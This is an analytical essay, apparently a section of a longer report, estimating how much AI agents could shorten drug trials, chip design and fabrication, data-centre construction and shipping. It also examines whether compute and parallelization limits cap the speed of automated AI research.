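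Amodei cites the minimum length of experiments, and the need to repeat them, as a reason to expect a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one. Even tenfold may be too much to expect in medicine, depending partly on what "a century of progress" means. It could mean ten times as many new treatments, or treatments as advanced as those of the next century. Parallel work can increase the number of treatments much more easily than it can make them that advanced.

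Approving ten times as many drugs as today would take about four times as many trial participants, even if AI chose candidates so well that none failed. By Sertkaya and Berger's averages, developing one approved drug takes about 5,300 participants, counting those in trials of candidates that fail. Without the failures, each approval would take about 2,100. The total would be lower if the drugs worked so well that small trials were enough.

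The forecast looks most doubtful for slow processes such as ageing. Amodei suggests that lifespans could double, and Zhavoronkov hopes that rentosertib's target will be useful against ageing itself. Researchers have built "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from signs such as chemical marks on DNA, and these could serve as a surrogate endpoint. But it would take 50 years to confirm that a drug that slows the clock in 60-year-olds also lets them live to 110.

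## How much can agents shorten manufacturing, construction and delivery?

A new medicine spends years in trials after it is designed. A new computer chip spends months in a factory, and the data centre that will house it may wait years for electricity. Physical processes take up some of this time, but a surprising amount is spent waiting in queues.

### From design to finished chip

Engineers first write code that describes what a chip should do. They test this description for mistakes, which is called verification, and turn it into a layout of transistors and wires. Sending the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out. A powerful chip that uses the newest technology usually takes two to three years to reach tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, surveyed 604 people who work on chips for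 its *2026 Functional Verification Study* and found that verification takes roughly half of project time.

The factory then builds the chips layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. ECIA's *Understanding Lead Times*, a guide from an association of component companies, puts the average at 1 to 1.5 days per layer. An older design with 40 to 50 layers takes about 40 days, and a newer one with 80 to 85 layers takes about twice as long. Another factory cuts up the wafer, packages the chips and tests them.

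| Stage | Usual time for an advanced chip | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | 2 to 3 years | Mostly labour, with some long simulations |
| Fabrication | 14 to 20 weeks | Waiting |
| Packaging and testing | 4 to 8 weeks | Waiting |
| Trying out the first chips | Often months | Labour and waiting |
| Making the chips for sale | Another 18 to 28 weeks | Waiting |
| Shipping | Days by air | Waiting |

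The fabrication figure comes from a 2021 article by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which EMSNow republished. It still seems about right, since TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC* (2025) gives about six months from tape-out to finished chip. A company can save some time by starting production before it has finished testing the first chips, but it may have to throw away the chips it makes early.

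OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is the best-known case of AI speeding up chip design. OpenAI says it and Broadcom went from design to tape-out in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own models. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT To Become Faster?* (2026) notes that the companies had worked together for 18 months before they announced their partnership in October 2025, so the nine months may leave out some of the groundwork. OpenAI had samples running in its laboratory in June 2026 and planned to deploy the chip by the end of the year, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell*.

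Suppose a similar chip would normally take 30 months to reach tape-out and another 12 months to reach a data centre. Cutting the 30 months to nine makes the design more than three times as fast, but the whole project only twice as fast. OpenAI has not said how much of the time saved came from its models and how much from Broadcom's experience or the chip's narrow purpose.

### How much does faster design help?

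In an essay on chip design, Wang distinguishes producing a design from getting it accepted, and applies Amdahl's law to a project that spends a fifth of its time generating the design. Wang calculates that a generator 20 times as fast would make the whole project only 1.235 times as fast, and that even an instant generator would make it only 1.25 times as fast. Wang chose the one-fifth share as an illustration and did not measure it in a real project.

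A second example of Wang's suggests that agents could save more time by helping a team avoid repeated verification than by generating designs faster. Changing an existing design takes 100 units of time: 20 to generate the change, 10 to coordinate and review it, and 70 to verify it. The 20-fold faster generator cuts the total to 81. But a change to one part of a chip may leave much of the earlier verification valid. If the team has to repeat only a quarter of it, and spends 4 units working out which quarter, the total falls to 32.5, a speedup of about 3.1. These numbers are also invented, and some small changes affect timing across the whole chip, so nearly everything has to be verified again.

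Wang then estimates the speedup for a complete chip, including fabrication and the tests that follow. The middle scenario assumes that agents make design four times as fast and verification twice as fast, with much smaller gains elsewhere. The whole project then runs 1.47 times as fast, and fabrication's share of the elapsed time rises from 20% to 29%. The pessimistic and optimistic scenarios give overall speedups of 1.16 and 2.0 times. All three depend on assumptions about each stage's share of project time and its speedup, so they are useful mainly for working out what it would take to deliver a chip in half the time.

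Some software vendors report much larger gains in verification. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, says it cut one validation loop from five weeks to less than a day. A project that had to go through that loop five times in a row would finish about 24 weeks sooner. But Cadence chose the example, which doesn't show how often projects repeat this loop or whether other work would delay them anyway.

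### What a mistake costs

If the first chips don't work, the company has to find the fault, correct the design and send it back to the factory. For an advanced chip, the company then waits roughly another six months and, by TechNode's figures, pays tens of millions of dollars again.

Suppose a chip project takes 30 months and design takes a fifth of that, or six months. An agent that designs 20 times as fast saves 5.7 months. If the first chips have a fault, manufacturing a corrected version takes another six months, plus perhaps two to find the fault, fix it and verify the new version. An agent that prevented the fault would save about eight months, even if it designed no faster than a person.

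Few custom chips work the first time they are manufactured. Siemens EDA's blog post *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of survey respondents who design custom chips had success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the historical figure at around 30%, falling to 24% before the 2024 survey. These older figures are less comparable because Siemens changed how it recruited respondents in 2024.

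The fall came as engineers were adopting AI. In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of respondents said they used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% used it broadly across the whole process, according to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026). The fall shows that AI has not yet solved the problem, but not that AI made the chips worse. Chips have become more complicated, with more processors, more software and stricter safety requirements, and Siemens EDA says the survey can't identify a single cause.

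Preventing mistakes saves more time than designing faster only if agents prevent them reliably. If agents raised first-time success from 5% to 30%, a quarter of projects would avoid an eight-month delay, saving an average of two months across all projects. To match the 5.7 months saved by faster design, agents would have to prevent an average of about 0.7 extra factory cycles per project. That could be possible because nearly all projects need at least one extra cycle and some need several.

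A slower agent that checks more thoroughly can be the better choice. If a failure delays the project by eight months, an extra month of checking saves time on average when it lowers the chance of failure by more than 12.5 percentage points.

Some mistakes can be fixed without repeating the full manufacturing cycle, because companies often hold back some half-finished wafers and can correct the wiring in their upper layers. If a fix affects only the last 30 of 80 layers, the factory needs 30 to 45 days instead of 80 to 120. An agent that finds a way to repair a fault by changing only those layers can save two months or more, even after the fault has reached the factory.

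### Waiting inside the factory

Wafers generally spend more of the 14 to 20 weeks of fabrication waiting for machines than inside them. ECIA identifies these waits between steps as the biggest cause of delay. According to an article on EmbeddedRelated, a factory could remove most of them by starting fewer wafers, but it would then produce fewer chips. Chip-making machines are so expensive that their owners want them busy nearly all the time.

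According to SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), the industry counts a factory as full when it uses more than 80% of its capacity, and usage passed 95% during the 2021 chip shortage. In the simple queue model used earlier for code review, going from 80% to 95% quadruples the average turnaround. The effect is probably smaller in a chip factory, because the time a machine takes per wafer varies less than the time a reviewer takes per change.

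In the same model, even a small improvement to a bottleneck machine could shorten turnaround a lot. Wang cites an industry analysis in which AI raised the throughput of some factory equipment by about 3% to 5%. If agents find a way to process 4% more wafers on a machine that is busy 95% of the time, its average turnaround falls by 44%, as long as the factory doesn't start more wafers. When customers want every chip they can get, the factory will probably start more, so its output will rise by 4% but the queue will return.

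A customer can also pay to move up the queue, which delays other customers. TechNode notes that OpenAI could get its chip in less than six months by paying the manufacturer, TSMC, a premium.

Other improvements speed up steps that take little of the total time. NVIDIA, TSMC and the software company Synopsys reported making some of the calculations for masks, the patterns that a factory prints onto wafers, 40 to 60 times as fast. The factory must still process every layer of each wafer afterwards. If the industry has too few machines, better scheduling will not be enough. A new factory takes 18 to 24 months to build on average, according to SIA.

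### Powering a data centre

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power and cooling equipment they need. Many of the waits in constructing one can overlap, unlike those in making a chip. The table gives a made-up but plausible schedule for a large data centre in the United States.

| Step | Can start after | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Find a site and design the building | | 6 |
| Get permits | Site and design | 9 |
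| Construct the building | Permits | 18 |
| Order and receive transformers | Site and design | 30 |
| Get a grid connection | Site and design | 48 |
| Install and test the computers | Everything else | 3 |

The longest chain runs through the grid connection and takes 57 months. The chain through the transformers takes 39 months and the one through the building takes 36. If agents halved the time for permits or construction, the data centre would open on the same date. If they halved the time for the site and design, it would open three months sooner, because the company could apply for its grid connection three months earlier.

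The best records of grid-connection waits are for power plants, which must queue before they can supply the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, found that plants completed in 2023 took a median of nearly five years to go from application to operation, up from less than two years for plants completed in 2008. The wait has stayed near that level. A report for the business association Advanced Energy United (2026) gives a median of five years in the queue in 2025, and Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives 4.8 years for plants that began operating in the first half of 2026.

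Data centres usually apply to the local utility for power, through a separate process from the queue for power plants. Their waits vary greatly by location. Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that large new ones might wait up to seven years. The queue for power plants can still delay data centres, because a utility short of electricity may be unable to accept a large new customer until another plant is running.

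Part of the wait is engineering work that agents could speed up. Engineers have to calculate whether existing lines can carry the extra power and what strengthening them would cost. When a project withdraws, they may have to redo the calculations for other projects in the queue. Withdrawals are common, and according to Interconnection.fyi, 245 gigawatts of projects left US queues in the first half of 2026.

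Suppose these studies take 12 of the 48 months in the example and agents reduce them to one. The data centre then opens after 46 months instead of 57, which is 1.24 times as fast. The other 36 of the 48 months go to building substations and lines, which need land, crews and equipment. Agents could also lengthen the queue, as with other permits, by helping developers apply for sites they will probably never use.

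A company can save more time by generating its own electricity until the grid connection is ready. In the example, this saves 18 months if the generators arrive in time, and the transformers become the longest wait. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average delivery time for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in 2025, or about 30 months. If the company orders the transformers three months before it finishes the design, the data centre can open after 36 months. Ordering them earlier wouldn't help, because construction and testing aren't complete until then.

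### A supercomputer in 122 days

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a data centre far faster than this in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The chipmaker Nvidia said that Colossus, a supercomputer with 100,000 of its H100 chips, took 122 days to build, and that training began 19 days after the first rack of computers arrived.

| Usual wait | What xAI did |
|---|---|
| Constructing a building | Moved into a disused appliance factory |
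| Building a cooling plant | Rented mobile cooling equipment |
| Getting a large grid connection | Ran gas turbines on trailers, with batteries to smooth the supply |
| Getting an air permit for the turbines | Started them without one, claiming a temporary exemption |

Connecting the site to the grid took much longer than building the computer. A supercomputer of that size needs about 150 megawatts, but the site could at first get only about eight from the grid. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's main power producer, approved 150 megawatts in November 2024, and a new substation began supplying it the following spring. This was about a year after the project was announced, and xAI had been using the supercomputer for most of that time.

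Building this fast had drawbacks that the 122-day figure doesn't measure. Gas turbines emit pollutants that harm people's lungs, and residents of nearby neighbourhoods objected. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs in early 2025. The county approved 15 in July of that year, about a year after the first ones started running.

The 122 days also exclude the time it took to manufacture the chips, and xAI could move so fast only because it had enough money to buy and rent scarce equipment. Agents could help another company copy the method by searching for empty factories near gas pipelines, comparing rental offers and planning deliveries so that electricians and computers arrive on the right days. But the number of suitable factories is limited, and a company can't rent a turbine that another company is already renting.

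### Parts and shipping

Shipping time depends on the route and the means of transport. A container ship takes two to three weeks to cross the Pacific from Shanghai to Los Angeles, and a cargo plane takes less than a day. Chips are light and valuable enough to fly. A large transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes, so it goes by sea and then by rail or a special lorry. An agent can choose a faster route or prepare the customs papers before the ship arrives, but the crossing will still take two weeks or more.

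ECIA explains that most chip orders take less than a full manufacturing cycle because companies hold stock at several stages. Distributors keep finished chips, which buyers can get without waiting for manufacturing. Manufacturers also keep a "die bank" of completed wafers that still need packaging and testing, so an order filled from there takes about four to eight weeks plus shipping. Only large or unusual orders normally have to start with a blank wafer. This helps explain why TechInsights' *Market Model* (2025) found average waits of only 12.0 weeks for automotive chips and 13.2 weeks for others.

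Better forecasts reduce the spare stock a factory has to buy and hold. Suppose a factory uses about 100 chips a week and each order takes 13 weeks to arrive. If weekly use typically differs from the forecast by 30 chips, the error over 13 weeks is about 30 × √13, or 108 chips. To have enough chips 95% of the time, the factory needs 1.65 times that many spares, or about 178. If an agent halves the forecasting error, the factory needs only about 89. The order still takes 13 weeks, but production doesn't stop while the factory waits for it. Better forecasting helps little with a newly designed chip, because nobody could have stocked it before the design existed.

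When nobody stocks an expensive part, the buyer can order it before knowing whether it will be needed. Suppose a data-centre developer is still waiting for a permit, and the transformers are on the critical path. Ordering them now would let the centre open several months earlier, which is worth $5 million, but the developer would lose a $500,000 deposit if the permit were refused. By the earlier rule for acting on a guess, it should order if the chance of getting the permit is above 9%. When many companies do this at once, the manufacturer's queue fills up with parts that some of them will never need. During the 2021 chip shortage, nervous customers ordered more chips than they could use, which made everybody else wait longer.

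## Do serial steps cap how fast automated research can go?

A company that can't get more chips or electricity this year could still get more research labour by running better agents on the chips it has. If AI systems did all the labour in AI research, they could improve the software behind AI, giving the company more or better agents to improve it further. Some researchers expect this loop to keep accelerating progress without new hardware, and call the result a software intelligence explosion. Others expect serial steps such as experiments to cap progress at a fixed multiple of today's pace, however many agents there are.

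Progress could still be very fast under a cap, depending on how high the cap is. A decade of progress at today's pace would take five years at twice that pace, but less than four months at 32 times that pace.

### Labour and experiment compute

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson borrows a standard formula from economics to state the case for a cap, which he then argues against:

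Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace of AI software progress, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, and each equals 1 today. The weight α is how much compute counts relative to labour. As in the model of software delivery, ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Enough labour can produce any pace if ρ is zero or more, but if ρ is below zero, the pace has a ceiling however much labour is added.

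Suppose the weights are equal, ρ is −0.2 and compute stays at 1. The formula becomes

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × L^−0.2)^−5

With a thousand times as much labour, L^−0.2 is about 0.25, and research goes 10.4 times as fast as today. As labour grows without limit, L^−0.2 shrinks to zero and the pace approaches 0.5^−5, or 32 times today's. The table shows the pace for other values of ρ, with compute fixed and equal weights.

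| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The bottom row is Amdahl's law. When ρ is −1, the formula becomes 1/(α + (1 − α)/L), where 1 − α acts as the share of time that agents speed up. Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep running the same experiments. A higher ρ means that they can replace some compute with extra labour, for example by designing smaller experiments.

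Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so people use estimates from other fields. Epoch AI cited Oberfield and Raval's σ estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which gives a cap of about six. Davidson says estimates for other parts of the economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, so the cap could be from 1.8 to 102. Demirer and colleagues estimated a σ of 0.25 for software delivery, which would give a cap of only 1.26.

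The cap also depends heavily on α, which Davidson treats as less important and sets at one half. With ρ at −0.2, raising α to 0.7 lowers the cap from 32 to 6, and reducing α to 0.3 raises the cap to over 400. Any single figure for the cap therefore depends on ρ and α, and nobody has measured either well.

### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee.

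The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, was 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. At that value, there is no cap on how fast automated research can go.

But companies may have bought the extra compute because their experiments had grown. An experiment that uses 1% of the compute of the largest training run needs more compute as that run grows. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest run becomes a hundred times bigger, the experiment costs ten times as much. When Whitfill and Wu replaced compute in their formula with the number of these near-frontier experiments, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour would not speed up research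 unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rose.

The same companies' records suggest either no cap or no speedup, depending on what researchers are assumed to need compute for. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. The version with no cap has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result.

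The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which leaves little basis for estimating how well labour replaces experiments. They admit that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

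The answer matters in Whitfill and Wu's model, which makes the improvement in algorithms per year proportional to *A*^φ × *F*^λ, where *A* is the quality of existing algorithms and *F* is research effort, which combines labour and compute. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, *F* has a ceiling. Progress can then keep accelerating only if φ is above 1, which means that each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case human researchers would eventually have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If φ is below 1, progress gradually slows once research effort reaches its ceiling, because good ideas become harder to find.

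### Would compute hold research back early?

Davidson gives several reasons to think that the borrowed estimates make the cap too low. Most of these estimates come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while a software intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers of the same kind, but agents might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

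Most estimates also cover short periods. Over longer ones, ρ seems to be close to zero, and the economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because people invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast agents could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That seems too quick, because even if agents redesigned a research programme in an afternoon, they would still have to check that the new kind of experiment gives reliable answers, which takes as long as the experiments do.

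A better reason is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If a new algorithm needs half as much compute to reach a given level of performance, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips, or finish each one sooner. The supply of experiments then grows along with the supply of labour, whereas the formula assumes it stays fixed.

This argument doesn't solve the problem for near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms also make the largest model more capable, so an experiment at 1% of its size still takes 1% of its compute. Davidson replies that researchers may not need such large experiments, because they can look for trends in smaller ones. He also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. The world can therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet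 algorithmic progress has not slowed.

This is good evidence against the extreme version of the claim, that progress depends only on near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate version, because the number of AI researchers also grew enormously during those years, which could have made up for the missing experiments. Larger models may also have helped by making new kinds of improvement possible.

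Davidson's most important argument is that research needs only one route to better AI that doesn't require much compute. Agents could improve scaffolds, produce better training data or learn to predict large results from small tests. The formula makes progress depend on the scarcer input, but if there are several routes, researchers will choose the one least limited by compute. Whether this gets around the cap depends on how much progress such a route allows before it needs a large training run.

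After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he also considers a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. But people disagree about how high the cap is, so this range is a statement of his view. Estimates from the five researchers Forethought interviewed don't narrow ρ down much. They expect a 2- to 20-fold speedup from 900 times the labour, which corresponds to a ρ between about −1 and −0.07.

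Davidson concludes that compute probably won't make much difference in the early stages, when labour has grown up to a thousandfold. The table of caps shows that this depends partly on what counts as much difference. With a thousand times the labour, research goes 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 10 times as fast if it is −0.2. Both are very fast, but a year's progress would take eleven days at the first speed and five weeks at the second. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone will one day produce, within a single year, gains equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

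### Three imaginary companies

The online essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tries to estimate the speedup without choosing a value for ρ. It compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
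| Their quality | Median of today's leading companies | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in years of one H100's work | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after it has automated research. Its 200,000 agents think 50 times as fast as people, so each can do 50 years of work in one calendar year.

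SlowCorp seems badly placed because a week leaves very little time to decide how to use so many chips. The essay guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its own year. It then argues that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar improvement and should also speed up progress at least tenfold. Its best guess is about twentyfold.

The comparison makes some allowance for the difficulty of using many people at once. NormalCorp has five times as many researchers as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. These two increases have about the same effect if multiplying SlowCorp's staff by five multiplies its output by 5^0.7, and multiplying NormalCorp's staff by 50 multiplies its output by 50^0.3. Both results are a little over three.

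The argument depends on whether losing labour slows research as much as gaining labour speeds it up. In Davidson's formula with equal weights, this is true only when ρ is 0, where a hundredfold cut in labour makes research 10 times slower and a hundredfold increase makes it 10 times faster. If ρ is −0.2, the cut makes research 17 times slower, but the increase makes it only 6 times faster. If ρ is −1, the cut makes it 51 times slower and the increase makes it 2 times faster. So someone who thinks SlowCorp would achieve almost nothing may have good reason to expect little from AutomatedCorp, because both follow if a shortage of either input severely limits research.

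The essay illustrates this objection with wheat farming, where a hundred times less water would ruin a crop but a hundred times more would hardly help. It replies that we have no reason to think extra labour stops being useful at today's mix of labour and compute. Compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the current boom, without the field reaching such a point. People 50 times slower than us could make the same argument about a company like NormalCorp, and they would be wrong to expect little from it.

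One reader of the essay raised the good objection that compute grew gradually, so researchers had time to adapt their methods. SlowCorp suddenly has 625,000 chips per researcher and only methods designed for far fewer. Much of its trouble would come from that mismatch, and it would do better in a world that had always had so many chips and so little time. It is hard to guess how much better, which makes the tenfold figure less useful as a starting point.

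Another reader argued that near-frontier experiments, rather than compute in general, are the scarce input. The reader thought the ten-million-fold growth in compute proves little, because training runs grew too, and doubted that any number of experiments on GPT-2-sized models could have led to reasoning or tool-using models. One commenter guessed that leading companies test new training methods using at least about 1% of the final run's compute.

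A company could get around this shortage by aiming for a smaller model. If AutomatedCorp planned its largest run at 10²⁵ operations, perhaps a thousandth of what it could manage, it could run many experiments close to that size. The commenter defending the essay estimates that this would give up a little more than four years of algorithmic progress, which AutomatedCorp would make up in less than three months at twenty times the usual pace. But this works only if the improvements found at 10²⁵ operations still work when the company eventually trains a larger model.

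The essay also tells readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from having 50 years to run a single computation, which is right because the company has only one year. But it leaves out how the agents' working time would be divided. To agents that think 50 times as fast as people, a two-day experiment lasts as long as a hundred days. If each round of research needs one such experiment, they can complete at most about 180 successive rounds in the year, however much they think between rounds. They would probably use the time to plan each round far better than people can and to run many lines of research at once, but the year's work would still not be equivalent to fifty years of research.

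### How many agents can research use at once?

The formula with labour and compute puts no ceiling on the speed of research if both inputs keep growing. Many growth models include a penalty for working in parallel, by making progress proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power λ below 1. If λ is 0.4, a hundredfold speedup takes 100,000 times as many researchers. These models still have no ceiling, because any speedup can be reached with enough researchers.

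Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't speed up research without limit. The paper gives the example of engineers trying to lower the cost of making robots in a factory. However many engineers join the project, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later. They have to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. A good simulator could let them test many changes at once, but they would need the simulator first.

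*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) had already credited Trammell with a milder version of the point. In this version, a growing population of AI researchers might do the easily divided tasks first, so researchers added later would be left with work that is harder to divide.

His new model adds a second input, parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing and recombining research. Anthropic's agent teams are one example. Research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together.

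Suppose a company has 1,000 agents and tools that can make good use of 2,000. Doubling the number of agents would double its research effort. But if the number of agents grows tenfold a year while the tools' limit only doubles, after two years the company will have 100,000 agents and its tools will be able to make good use of only 8,000. Its research effort will have grown eightfold instead of a hundredfold. Buying more agents would then achieve nothing, so the company should improve its tools instead.

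Trammell distinguishes three outcomes once AI has automated research, assuming that the usual models predict an explosion.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | It accelerates as the usual models predict |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research inputs | It still accelerates, but the explosion comes more slowly |
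| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may settle at a higher steady rate, without accelerating indefinitely |

Economists usually ask whether algorithm quality has grown faster than the research inputs used to improve it. If it has grown more slowly, both Trammell's model and the usual ones predict that automation won't cause an explosion without more inputs. If it has grown faster, the usual models predict an explosion, but in Trammell's the result also depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. He thinks this technology has kept up so far because the number of researchers grew slowly, so the historical record is weak evidence of what would happen if that number rose a thousandfold.

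He gives two reasons why AI research can't use unlimited numbers of agents. First, each experiment has steps that must run in order, like the updates in a training run, so only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten it. Second, a company couldn't skip the search by trying every possible model. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion versions, and storing them would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

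The other reason is coordination, which already limits much smaller teams of agents. Trammell expects automated researchers to coordinate much better than people, since they can share code, experiment logs and their whole memory of a project. He thinks the number that can work together will make a large one-time jump, after which progress will again depend on improving the tools. Agents are also too alike at present, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

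Liang takes a stricter view of coordination and argues that finding a genuinely new idea is serial, so extra agents don't help at all. On this view, a research system can speed up only by thinking faster. One that thought a hundred times as fast as a person could do a year of such thinking in less than four days. But Liang assumes in the model that this work is serial, which seems too strong, because separate groups often pursue rival ideas and only one has to be right. The four-day figure also excludes any experiments the system would need to run.

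Trammell argues only that forecasts have left out a quantity that could matter a lot and that hardly anyone has tried to measure. He doesn't claim that parallelization will prevent an explosion or even delay one. Agents could also speed up research by becoming smarter, by being more varied than human teams, or by not leaving to found rival companies.

### An experiment with more and more agents

To measure it, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small open language model, train more efficiently. Researchers could see how progress grows with the number of agents, at what point extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in the way, and how much that point rises with better coordination tools.

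The fixed period is meant to separate two reasons a large group might make disappointing progress. Its members may not work well together, or they may have already found the easy improvements. One way to tell these apart would be to compare 10 agents working for 100 hours with 100 agents working for 10 hours, so that both groups have 1,000 agent-hours. If both also have the same total compute for experiments and the smaller group gets further, the difference is the progress lost by working in parallel.

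Trammell's paper on the model, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying the improvements already made to NanoGPT. If each improvement helps about as much without the others as with them, different teams could have found them at the same time. If an improvement works only with an earlier one, people probably had to find the two in order. This would be easy to test, because anyone can rerun the training with different combinations of changes. Ten improvements give 1,024 combinations.

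NanoGPT is convenient to study because its training runs take minutes, but that also makes the results hard to apply to large models. A group improving NanoGPT can complete dozens of rounds in a day. With week-long runs, the same group would have far fewer chances to learn from its results, so an experiment on NanoGPT would probably overstate how much extra agents can speed up frontier research. Repeating the experiment with an artificial delay before each result would show how much the wait matters. As far as I know, nobody has published such a test.

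### Research outside computing

Physical experiments take longer, so the limit on how much parallel work helps should matter more in other sciences. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that running experiments in parallel raises throughput but often doesn't produce the decisive result any sooner. Drug trials are the clearest example of this.

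Luuk adds that if tests were cheap and quick, researchers could try everything, and intelligence would matter less. Intelligence matters most where tests are slow and expensive, because choosing tests well avoids long waits. This is a reason to expect very capable agents to be useful in biology, even though each experiment takes as long as before. Luuk accepts that purely digital fields are an exception, since their tests can run quickly and in parallel. AI research is digital, but its largest experiments take weeks or months, so it only partly fits that exception.

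In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones models AI's effect on a field as depending on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The same AI system can therefore transform software design but do much less for cancer treatment.

When the bottlenecks are strong, Amdahl's law roughly applies, so if AI already does half of a field's work at ten times the old speed, raising that share to 80% helps more than making the AI faster. Jones calls the benefit of better AI in a field its "marginal returns to intelligence". Where these returns are low, funders would do better to pay for quicker experiments or for AI that can do new kinds of task.

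### What AI companies' own research shows so far

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude leads. The company has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

It would be easy to conclude that experiments are already holding Anthropic back, but this result would be unsurprising even if every experiment were instant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a cap for research in which people still do some of the tasks. If AI can do a share *a* of them and has unlimited compute, research can go at most

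1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

times as fast as people could manage alone, where σ now measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. With *a* at 26%, the cap is 1.35 if the tasks have to go together in fixed proportions, and 1.8 if σ is 0.5. Leading 26% of the work under supervision is not quite the same as being able to do 26% of the tasks, but the calculation shows how little one should expect at this stage.

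In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for AI progress to accelerate by itself. The condition depends on the product of three percentages: how much better algorithms get when research effort rises by 1%, how much more capable AI gets when algorithms improve by 1%, and how much research effort rises when AI gets 1% more capable. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. For example, if the first two are 1.2 and 1, the third has to be above 0.83. They judge that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to meet this condition.

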